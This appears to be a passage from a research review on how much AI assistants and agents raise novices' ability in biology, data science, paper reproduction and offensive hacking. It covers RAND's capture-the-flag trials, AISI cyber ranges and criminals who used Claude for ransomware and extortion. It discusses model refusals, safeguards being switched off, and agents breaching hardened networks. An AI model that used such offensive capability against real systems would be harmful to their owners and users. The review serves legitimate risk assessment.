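Scale Labs says it kept the study on computers to limit possible harm. Nobody tried to carry out the novices' designs, so a high score shows only that a design met the marking criteria. Hong and colleagues, whose Boston trial found no clear benefit for the full laboratory sequence, warn that strong results on knowledge tests may overstate how much AI helps with physical experiments.

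*From Protocol to Pipette* concludes from the two studies that AI is lowering the intellectual barriers faster than the physical ones, but the results don't divide that neatly. Many AI users in Boston failed at choosing which pieces of DNA would fit together, a task they could do on a computer, while novices in this study did well on a related design task. The two tasks were not identical, and the novices in this study could all program, which may have let them check a design before submitting it. Programming skill may determine how much a person gains from AI, even among people equally unfamiliar with the biology.

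Some physical steps can also become programming problems. Liu and colleagues asked o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, to write code for a robot that mixes liquids. A person described the set-up, supplied photographs and the manufacturer's instructions, and passed back error messages. The model corrected its errors, and the robot joined the DNA correctly in all three experiments. The robot replaced manual skill only for that step, and someone still had to prepare the equipment and check the result.

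*From Protocol to Pipette* calls for a trial in which novices design an experiment with AI and leave the physical work to trained staff or an automated laboratory. The control group would need the same staff or laboratory, because either might make an experiment succeed without AI, even a poorly designed one.

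## Coding and data analysis beyond the worker's own skill

The novices who attempted the coding tasks in the biology study could already program, so that study could not show what AI does for people who lack the skill. Harmless office and classroom tasks suit this question better because researchers can recruit more people, mark the results easily and then test what the participants can do without AI.

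### Consultants doing data science

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, report a trial in which management consultants at Boston Consulting Group attempted data science tasks that the firm would normally give to a specialist. The trial took place in March and April 2024 and began with 573 consultants, most of whom had never written code or knew only the basics. About half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4, then its newest model. The others could use Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each group had up to 20 minutes of training in its tools.

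Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, which the researchers picked at random from three:

- Coding: write a Python program that cleans and combines two messy data files and answers a question about customers.
- Statistics: find the mistakes in an AI's plan for an analysis, and interpret charts of a model's errors.
- Prediction: use past football results to work out how predictable each match was.

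The firm's data scientists designed the tasks with OpenAI so that GPT-4 could help but would give a wrong answer if a user gave it the whole task. To set an expert benchmark, 44 data scientists from the firm did the same tasks without AI.

| Task | Control group, points below the experts | ChatGPT group, points below the experts | Gain with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 |
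| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 17 |

The coding score measures how many of ten necessary steps a person got right. Only five people with ChatGPT got all ten right, and nobody in the control group did. Counting only perfect programs would have missed most of the benefit.

In an earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT users matched the experts at coding. In the later version, they limit this conclusion to users who already had some coding skill, and report that these users also matched the experts at statistics.

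If the execution account is right, the least skilled people should gain most. The earlier version reports this pattern for coding and statistics, but the averages support it clearly only for statistics. On the coding task, people with experience gained 51 points, moving from 56 points below the experts to 5 below, which is slightly more than the overall average gain. On the prediction task they gained 27 points, compared with 17 or 18 overall. A little skill may have helped people run ChatGPT's code and judge its answers.

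Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and those who had used it earlier did no better than the control group. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which adds strength only while someone is wearing it. But five questions can detect only a large difference, and the control group had also spent up to three hours practising. The result is therefore evidence that people didn't learn noticeably more with ChatGPT than with Google, though both groups may have learned something. ChatGPT users also came away with too much faith in the model. For four problems that it could not solve, they rated its chances of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did.

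GPT-4 is several generations old, so the size of these gains is mainly of historical interest. A current coding agent could probably finish the coding task with little help.

### Delegating the work or asking for explanations

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a trial with a more thorough test of learning, supported by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They studied 52 developers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a set of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once, so they were novices only at this library. The developers had 35 minutes to complete two short tasks, with written instructions and examples. Half also had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request.

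The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 26 people with AI finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. If AI made no difference, all four failures would be in the control group about one time in 18.

Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the control group. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails). The control group had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to debug.

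In an earlier pilot with 20 people, 60% of the control group finished both tasks, compared with 90% of the AI group, and the AI group was clearly faster. Screen recordings showed people in the control group struggling with ordinary Python syntax, such as how to format text. Shen and Tamkin gave everyone in the main trial hints about syntax, and the clear difference in speed disappeared. The hints may not be the whole reason, because the pilot was small and involved different people. But much of the assistant's benefit in the pilot may have come from giving people syntax when they needed it, even though any Python manual covers it.

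Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping the control group away from AI in two other pilots, which used a different recruitment platform. In the first, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite a stricter warning.

From the recordings of the main trial, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
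|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

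People who asked for explanations scored much higher on the quiz than those who delegated, and took only a few minutes longer. This doesn't prove that asking for explanations helped them learn, because the groups were tiny and people chose how to work. The more curious or able may have asked more questions. Anthropic makes no causal claim about the patterns. The four people who delegated everything are the most informative about uplift, because they finished fastest and met few or no errors but scored poorly on the quiz.

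### Better programs and weaker recall

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, compared AI with web search. They recruited 59 computer science students at the University of New South Wales and analysed the results of 55, nearly all with a year or less of experience programming in C. The students had 30 minutes for three short C exercises. One group used ChatGPT-4.5, and the other used Google with its AI features turned off. Automated tests marked the code.

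The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the exercises and the search group 69%. The students then answered ten questions about programming and their own solutions, without seeing their code, and answered them again 48 hours later. The ChatGPT group scored 41% the first time and 39% the second, while the search group scored 53% and 52%. The gap was already present right after the session, and neither group forgot noticeably faster. Immediately after the session, 85% of the search group could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group.

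The search group also worked longer, 24 minutes on average against 16, so the trial cannot separate the effect of extra time from that of deeper thought. Some questions tested whether students remembered details of their own code, and a student who had pasted in a solution might understand the general idea without remembering them. About half of the ChatGPT users had worked that way, giving it the instructions or starter code and accepting its solution. The others wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check it.

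Other studies have found no loss of learning. In *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich gave 275 students either an AI tutor that offered only hints, unrestricted ChatGPT, or ordinary web resources. AI could improve performance on a programming task, but the groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the concepts. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that undergraduates who studied a new topic with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests, partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information. The gain was still there a week later. The effect of AI on learning probably depends on whether people use it to study or to get a job done.

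### Why a test of knowledge can miss uplift

A person can hand in a working program without knowing why it works, so execution can improve while understanding stays the same or gets worse. If Bergh and Vassar had given their students only the recall test, ChatGPT would have appeared to do harm, although its users had written better programs. Researchers have to mark what people produce while they still have the tool to detect this kind of uplift. For the same reason, a person's training is a poorer guide to what they can do than it was before AI.

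Uplift without learning also depends on continued access to the assistant. The physicists who learned to build the TEA laser kept the skill, but a consultant who loses ChatGPT has to go back to searching the web. A company can end this kind of uplift by closing a user's account, unless the user has downloaded a model.

### Agents that reproduce published research

When an agent can do a whole task, the person using it may add little. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised experiment on reproducing results from 20 published papers. Five members of the research team, all with master's degrees in data science, made 25 attempts with a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 25 without AI. The attempts without AI took 2.11 times as long, and five of them reached the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, it needed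 no help once someone had started it. The experiment measured speed more than ability because the participants already had the skill. The team also had no verified answers to check the results against.

Several benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) test the systems without a human user. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses the code and data behind published papers. At the hardest level, an agent gets the code, the data and a short introductory file. It has to install the right software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a certain model was. The grader compares its answers with known results.

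Siegel and colleagues reported a best early score of 22.2% on the hardest tasks, *CORE-Bench Hard*. The leaderboard's maintainers later declared the benchmark solved, after a run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer already in one of the files. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in their corrected version. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks with one program that lets a model run code and use files, and 95% with another.

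*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) set agents the harder task of reproducing 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, including writing the code and running the experiments. The papers' own authors helped write the marking schemes, which divide the work into 8,316 small items, so an agent can earn marks for partial progress. A language model does the marking.

Two newer benchmarks measure what agents could do in autumn 2026. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 machine-learning papers from a 2025 conference, with one preselected result to reproduce from each. *PAPERBENCHX* (UniPat AI, 2026) covers 93 papers in fields such as chemistry, optics, biology and robotics, and agents have to use each field's specialist software.

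| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected CORE-Bench, from Nadgir and colleagues | Code and data | Right answers about the output | 100% of 39 tasks |
| RECLAIM, from Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper, code, data and trained model | The reported result, within a set tolerance | 41% of 34 papers |
| RECLAIM | Paper, code and data | The same | 27% of 33 papers |
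| RECLAIM | Paper and data | The same | 15% of 33 papers |
| *PAPERBENCHX* | Paper, task description and specialist software | More than 90% of the marks | 14% of 93 papers |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the tests used different agents. Salunkhe and colleagues tested three models that anyone can download and one from Meta. None was among the strongest, so the best agents of late 2026 would probably do better. The agents tested on *PAPERBENCHX* included GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest public models. It earned 59% of the marks on average but fully reproduced only 13 papers, and 71 papers were not fully reproduced by any agent. As with the consultants, the agents look much better when they are scored on partial progress than when only finished work is counted.

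### Known results and unstated details

A reproduction test measures little besides execution, because the method and result are already published and an agent gets no credit for discovery. *NatureBench* (2026), which covers agents' attempts to match the best published results, likewise describes the targets of reproduction tests as "known findings".

An agent could copy the reported result from the paper. On PAPERBENCHX, the evaluators delete the agent's outputs, run its program again on a clean system without internet access, and mark only what the new run produces. On RECLAIM, a language model traces every number back to the run that produced it, and a copied number scores zero. Human graders who marked the same runs mostly agreed with the model's verdicts.

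These tests are hard largely because scientific papers "are not executable specifications", as *PAPERBENCHX* puts it. A paper on a simulated antenna may not state how finely the software should divide up the space, because everyone in the laboratory uses the same setting. Collins calls this relational knowledge, which the authors could write down but did not think to mention. A wrong guess can produce a program that runs without errors and gives plausible numbers for the wrong physical system, much as some copies of the TEA laser looked right but did not work.

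When authors release their code, readers can copy these choices even if nobody has explained them, as visitors copied the short lead of a working laser. The falling success rates on RECLAIM fit this comparison but don't prove it, because authors chose what to release, and those who released no code may have done work that is harder to reproduce. Researchers could test this more cleanly by giving agents the same papers with and without the code. Human researchers also struggle without the code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort that reproduced only 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

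As with the laser's lead in 1971, an agent that works out an unpublished setting has, strictly speaking, supplied new knowledge, but it has only recovered a setting the authors had already used.

Missing details cannot explain all the failures. Even with the code, data and trained model, the best agent on RECLAIM failed on 59% of the papers. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the available computing time, so most agents stopped well before the limit. The agents' most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers.

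## The RAND trial of novice hackers and its repeat with a coding agent

The management consultants and the biology novices used chatbots, while the agents in the reproduction tests needed almost no human help. RAND has tried both arrangements on the same set of hacking exercises. It first gave them to people with and without chatbots and found no clear benefit from AI. It then gave them to a coding agent, which solved them all.

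### Three chains of exercises

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps would-be attackers who are not experts. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the resulting randomised controlled trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had AI.

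The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a person attacks a practice system and proves success by finding a hidden string of text. RAND arranged them in three chains, each following a simulated attack from beginning to end through a series of questions. Together the chains covered networks, operating systems and software flaws. Participants had up to eight hours.

RAND sorted the participants into skill tiers and compared novices with technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The AI group used chatbots running leading 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

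### A gain too uncertain to rely on

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

A trial of this size could easily miss a useful effect. Suppose that 38% of 40 novices with AI finished, compared with 20% of 40 without it. The 95% confidence interval for that 18-point gap would run from about −1 to 37 points. The comparison between tiers would be even less certain. If both tiers were that size, the 13-point difference between the novices' 18-point gap and the technical participants' 5-point gap would have a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. The larger gap for novices is therefore only weak evidence for the execution account. Technical participants may also have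 had less room to improve on the easiest chain.

The harder chains had the opposite problem. Nearly everyone failed them, and a count of finished chains misses partial progress. The failures do show that a 2025 chatbot was not enough to get a beginner, or even a fairly technical user, through a long exercise in a day.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both figures leave out everyone who failed, so those who finished with AI may be different kinds of people from those who finished without it. If AI helps some weaker novices finish, they will probably be slow, and their times will make AI look less useful than it was.

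### Help in getting started

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, a boost on all the tasks.

RAND uses "execution" more narrowly than the execution account does, where it means turning a known method into a result. A beginner who doesn't know which program to open has failed to do that just as much as one who fails at the last step, so help with getting started is still help in carrying out a published technique.

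The pattern may also arise because few people reach the later questions, which makes an effect there harder to see. AI also helps some weaker novices pass the first question, so the AI users who reach the next one are less skilled on average than the people in the control group who do. This difference could hide real help from the AI. Researchers could avoid this by starting some participants halfway along a chain, with the first half already done for them.

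If AI mainly helps novices get started, it may increase the number of people who keep trying more than it increases their skill. RAND advises companies' security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers. It also recommends that future studies focus on bottlenecks, the steps where a little help could quickly lead to many more successful attacks.

### Models that refused to help

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request. Of those, 40% (a fifth of the AI group, or about 16 people) needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down.

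The Boston biology trial removed such filters, whereas RAND measured what a novice gets from a public chatbot with its safeguards on. That is the right measure for a company that wants to know the effect of its product as sold, but it probably understates what the same model could do for someone who had found a way around the safeguards. RAND can't estimate the gap by comparing participants who were refused with the rest, because those who got further may have asked more pointed questions and met more refusals as a result. Adding a third group with unfiltered models would have let RAND measure it.

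Refusals have since become more common in at least one company's models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals matter less for models with downloadable weights, since users can alter them. Such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's internal tests in 2025, and the gap has narrowed since.

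### The same exercises with a coding agent

In June 2026, RAND published a second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. They typed plain requests that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program froze. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the model fees totaled less than $20.

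| | Trial | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the exercises | 157 people, half of them with AI | A coding agent, with researchers typing the requests |
| Models | Leading models of 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Form of the AI | Chatbot | Agent that runs its own code |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | All solved |

The times and costs are slightly less certain because, in at least one case, a model took advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Traces of the earlier run gave the second model a head start, whereas ideally each time would be measured on a fresh system. The finding that the agent could solve the exercises does not depend on the second run, because another model had already solved the exercise or part of it. Sperisen and colleagues treat the incident as a warning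 that agents could exploit systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack.

### What changed between the two studies

Three things changed at once, and each could have raised the success rate.

The repeat used newer models. RAND describes the trial's models as the best of August 2025 and the repeat as a test of what AI could do in April 2026. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete four times out of five had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, models would be able to complete tasks about three times as long after eight months. Some of the trial's participants also used models that were already old when it began.

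The second change was that the AI could run code. With a chatbot, participants had to pass every suggestion and error message back and forth by hand. Claude Code worked without participants and could make perhaps dozens of attempts in the time a beginner would need for one. The corrected CORE-Bench tests showed that the software around a model can matter a great deal by itself.

Finally, the human in the repeat only had to install the agent, state the goal and restart a frozen program, whereas participants in the trial had to think of questions, choose between answers, notice when a line of attack was hopeless and keep going for hours. The repeat therefore removed the mistakes people make in using a model, such as the biology novices' rejection of correct answers, along with tiredness and discouragement.

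The two studies cannot show how much of the gain came from newer models and how much from letting the models run code. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to four groups, using either the 2025 or the 2026 models, as either chatbots or agents. If most of the gain came from running code, people using the older models as agents should do nearly as well as those using the newer models as agents.

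Records of misuse are still inconclusive on this point. Anthropic found that the danger of malicious users' activity did not depend on the platform they used to reach its models, such as a coding agent. The most dangerous users differed from the rest in the techniques they asked about. But Anthropic expects that as attacks grow more autonomous, the software people build around a model will become a better indicator of danger than the techniques they ask about.

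### A demonstration without a control group

The repeat had no participants to assign, so it was not a randomised comparison. RAND compared an agent tested in 2026 with people tested months earlier, and its own researchers operated the agent. They knew that every exercise had a solution and roughly how long to wait for one. They also decided which requests to the agent counted as using no expert knowledge, which is hard for an expert to judge.

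These weaknesses matter less for the harder exercises. A control group is most useful when some people would have succeeded anyway, but almost nobody in the trial solved these exercises, even with a chatbot and a full day. The agent solved them all. No plausible difference between the groups could explain so large a gap, so the repeat is strong evidence that the agent could do work that the trial's participants could not.

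The repeat did not test whether novices would get the same result from the agent. Sperisen and colleagues say that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these exercises, though they concede that installing and running it may still put off some non-technical people. They expect this barrier to fall, partly because a chatbot can talk someone through the installation. Their expectation is reasonable, but some novices might still stop too early, approve a bad plan or fail to recognise a frozen program. A trial of the agent with a few dozen novices would test the claim directly and cost far less than the original trial.

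### A student with an agent and older models

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a much smaller study, gives some idea of what happens when a beginner does have an agent. It followed one undergraduate at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria for almost a year. She had about six years' experience of operating and engineering computer systems, but had taken only one university course in security and never tried a capture-the-flag challenge. After practising on easier exercises, she used an open-source hacking agent to attempt five challenges from a national competition.

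She solved four of the five. The agent ran mostly on Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, which was also one of the chatbots in RAND's trial. This suggests that an agent could help a beginner make some progress even with older models, although the exercises were different and she was already skilled with computers.

To judge her results, the researchers surveyed 29 people who had tried the same competition exercises. She was faster than their average on two of the exercises she solved and slightly slower on a third. The fourth took her seven hours, compared with an average of under two, partly because the agent could not use one of its tools properly and she had to do a calculation by hand. She gave up on the remaining exercise after ten hours and 20 attempts. Only one of the four respondents who had tried it succeeded.

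She usually tried more approaches than the others and spent less time on each. She reported that not knowing "how and where to start" had held her back before the study. The agent gave her an overview of the possible approaches and broke the work into steps, which is close to what RAND calls onboarding. The agent could also do much of the work itself.

The study cannot measure uplift. Its only novice is also one of its two authors, and nobody knows how she would have done without the agent. The survey's respondents chose to answer and reported their own times from memory, and many of them used AI themselves. Schachner and Wachter acknowledge these limits and decline to run significance tests on a single case. Their account is most useful for describing where a capable beginner gets stuck.

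### Strong and weak teams in hacking competitions

Hacking competitions provide much larger samples. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, held a three-day competition called NeuroGrid in November 2025. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. All the teams faced the same 36 challenges.

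| Comparison | Teams with AI against human-only teams |
|---|---|
| Success rate, all active teams | 3.2 times as high |
| Success rate, challenges of medium difficulty | Up to 3.89 times as high |
| Success rate, top 5% of teams | 1.69 times as high (27% against 16%) |
| Speed, top teams | Three to four times faster |
| Speed, lower-ranked teams | 12.5% slower |

Strong teams gained the most speed from AI, while the weakest teams with AI were slower than similar teams without it, often because their agents got stuck in loops and nobody stopped them. But AI's advantage in the share of challenges solved was smaller among the top teams than across the whole field. In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more speed than technical people. The tools may explain part of this difference, since an agent that gets stuck can waste hours while its user waits.

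Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* adds figures from the company's 2026 competition for businesses. Agents had accounts on 54 teams, including 17 of the top 25 (68%) and 16 of the next 75 (21%). Pogorelec (2026) observes in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the teams bringing agents were the ones that needed help least.

The teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have been better to begin with. This self-selection can produce a large difference in results even if AI has no effect. Suppose strong teams solve 60% of the challenges and weak teams 10%, with or without AI. If half of the AI teams are strong but only a tenth of the others are, the AI teams will average 35% and the others 15%, so AI will appear to have more than doubled the success rate. Hack The Box acknowledges that its 2026 figures do not show that agents caused the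 better results.

Comparing only the top teams reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the best teams with AI may still differ from the best teams without it. It also favors the group with more teams. In NeuroGrid, the best of 958 human-only teams solved all 36 challenges, and the best of 120 AI teams solved 32. The best of 958 will usually beat the best of 120 even if the two kinds of team are equally good.

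The weakest teams in such a competition are also a poor substitute for RAND's novices, because they chose to enter. Hack The Box has a commercial interest in concluding that human expertise remains valuable, though its speed figures do support that conclusion for the tools of 2025. RAND's small randomised trial is better evidence of the effect on beginners than the company's data from a thousand teams.

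### Attackers without ready-made code

Security specialists have long used the term "script kiddie" for someone who attacks computers with programs written by others. Sperisen and colleagues argue that script kiddies used to need skilled programmers to turn even a publicly known flaw into working code and pass it on. A coding agent can now write that code on request and run it. The researchers conclude that "very soon, if not now", novices will be able to attack many systems whose owners have not installed the fix for a known flaw.

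This is the simplest case of the execution account, in which the flaw is public and the agent supplies only the skill to use it. The gain is smaller where ready-made code was easy to find, because novices could already use it. It is greatest where nobody has released a working program, or where the program needs changes a beginner could not make. To measure this gain, a trial would have to give its control group the ready-made tools as well as internet access.

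RAND's exercises support the argument only in part. The designers built a way into each system, so the agent never had to search a secure system and give up. Nobody was watching and a clumsy attempt carried no penalty, whereas real owners may notice an intruder, close the gap or call the police. SC Media describes a test in which an agent worked for an hour, made about 500 tool calls and missed a weakness that a human analyst found in about five minutes. The researchers concluded that agents tend to repeat a method that has failed, but do well with direction and a clear target. Capture-the-flag exercises provide such a target.

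Agents also do less well on ordinary products with no planted flaw. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current software and hardware of this kind, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 30% of the medium ones, up from 15% (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Attackers with such a model would still fail often, but the success rate is rising fast and they lose little when an attempt fails.

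The objection about defenders is weakest for neglected systems, which are the ones RAND's claim concerns, because a machine that goes unpatched is probably also unmonitored. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

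RAND makes no such claim about systems with active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also help defenders, which a test of attack alone doesn't measure. AISI staff spent two weeks using leading models to look for set-up mistakes in a test copy of their own computing platform, and found and fixed several real problems. But David Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). RAND recommends tests with live defenders, but warns that they cost more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

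### From undefended ranges to a hardened network

AISI's own tests have moved part of the way towards that by using cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes the International AI Safety Report 2026's view that AI could assist with attacks but could not reliably carry out a long one alone. That view was out of date within months, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI describes both ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has access.

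AISI added strong security controls to its next range, Zero Energy, and planted no way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken in anyway. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. All three worked as agents on the same network, so the newer models probably made the difference. This suggests that the change of model also contributed to RAND's second result, though it does not show how much.

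Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median time and cost of a successful run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer.

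Zero Energy answers some of the objections to RAND's exercises. Its designers followed many recommended practices, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the security design. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Good security settings alone did not stop these models, but the test does not show how the models would fare against a team actively defending the network.

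The models also had their safeguards switched off, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the attack with the same product. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It gave the models only a goal, so humans were even less involved than in RAND's repeat. The uplift would presumably be enormous for a novice with the same access, since almost no novice could break into such a network alone.

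The execution account explains Zero Energy less well than it explains RAND's exercises. According to Zorz, the models did their own security research, formed and tested hypotheses, built tools and devised new techniques. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. A route through a particular network is always new in a sense, because nobody has attacked that network before, but it may only combine published methods. Whether the models' techniques were new depends on what was already in print, as it did with the lead of the TEA laser.

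## Attacks by low-skilled criminals using coding assistants

RAND and AISI tested AI on practice systems, where the researchers knew who was attacking and with what tools. After a real attack, investigators have to infer both from chat logs, leaked files and the damage. In two well-documented cases, Anthropic and Amazon concluded that low-skilled criminals had relied on AI for most of the technical work.

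### A ransomware seller who depended on Claude

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand money for the key. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a seller in Britain who used Claude to develop several versions of ransomware. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025 and charged between $400 and $1,200, depending on the package.

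Anthropic concluded from the seller's use of Claude that this person appeared unable to write the encryption, hide the program from security software or fix complex bugs without help. But Anthropic could see only what the seller asked for, not what the seller could have done alone. Some of the developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial used Python every week but had an assistant write all their code, and their chat logs alone might have made them look like beginners. Repeated failure to fix simple bugs would be better evidence of inability than requests for finished code. Anthropic did not publish the seller's conversations, so outsiders cannot check which of these it saw.

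Anthropic's evidence of low skill is clearer in the case of North Korean workers who held remote programming jobs at Western companies under false identities. Its simulated examples of their questions include how to check whether a programming language is installed and what a smiley made of punctuation marks means. A skilled programmer might ask an assistant to write a whole program, but would hardly need to ask the first question.

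The methods behind the ransomware were mostly public, although Anthropic calls it "novel". The encryption follows published standards, and security specialists already had names for the evasion techniques. Claude wrote working code that combined these methods and fixed it when something failed, while the seller kept asking for improvements. The execution account predicts this kind of help.

Anthropic's technical analysis found the ransomware capable, but the company names no buyer or victim, and reports no failure by the seller before it closed the seller's account. The case is therefore evidence that someone who apparently lacked the skill could produce and advertise such a program, but not that anyone bought it or used it successfully.

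The same report describes two criminals who knew more. One was a Russian-speaking developer who understood the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write malicious programs. Copies of the programs appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. The developer may already have been using them against victims, or someone may only have been testing whether security software would detect them.

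The other criminal used the coding agent Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, and ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic argues that one person with AI can now do the work of a criminal team. This person had given the agent detailed written instructions on preferred methods, so the case is better evidence that AI saves labour than that it makes up for missing skill.

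### Six hundred firewalls

A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), investigated a Russian-speaking attacker who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS published its account, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), on 20 February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026).

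The attacker had left plans, notes, stolen data and source code for tools on a publicly accessible server. These files gave Amazon better evidence than chat logs would have, because they showed what happened when the attacker tried to follow the AI's advice.

Amazon rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. Its investigators relied on several signs:

- The tools were crude, with comments that merely repeated the names of functions and more effort spent on presentation than on reliability.
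- The attacker could run standard hacking programs but could not adapt them or find out why an attempt had failed.
- The attacker kept plans and stolen passwords unencrypted on the open server.

The record of failed attempts is the most convincing of these. The crude code shows only that the attacker used an AI's work without improving it, which a skilled person in a hurry might also do. Carelessness is also a poor guide to skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts. One of them ran an automated search through 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys developers had left in the code, but also exposed a server's address and several of their own passwords.

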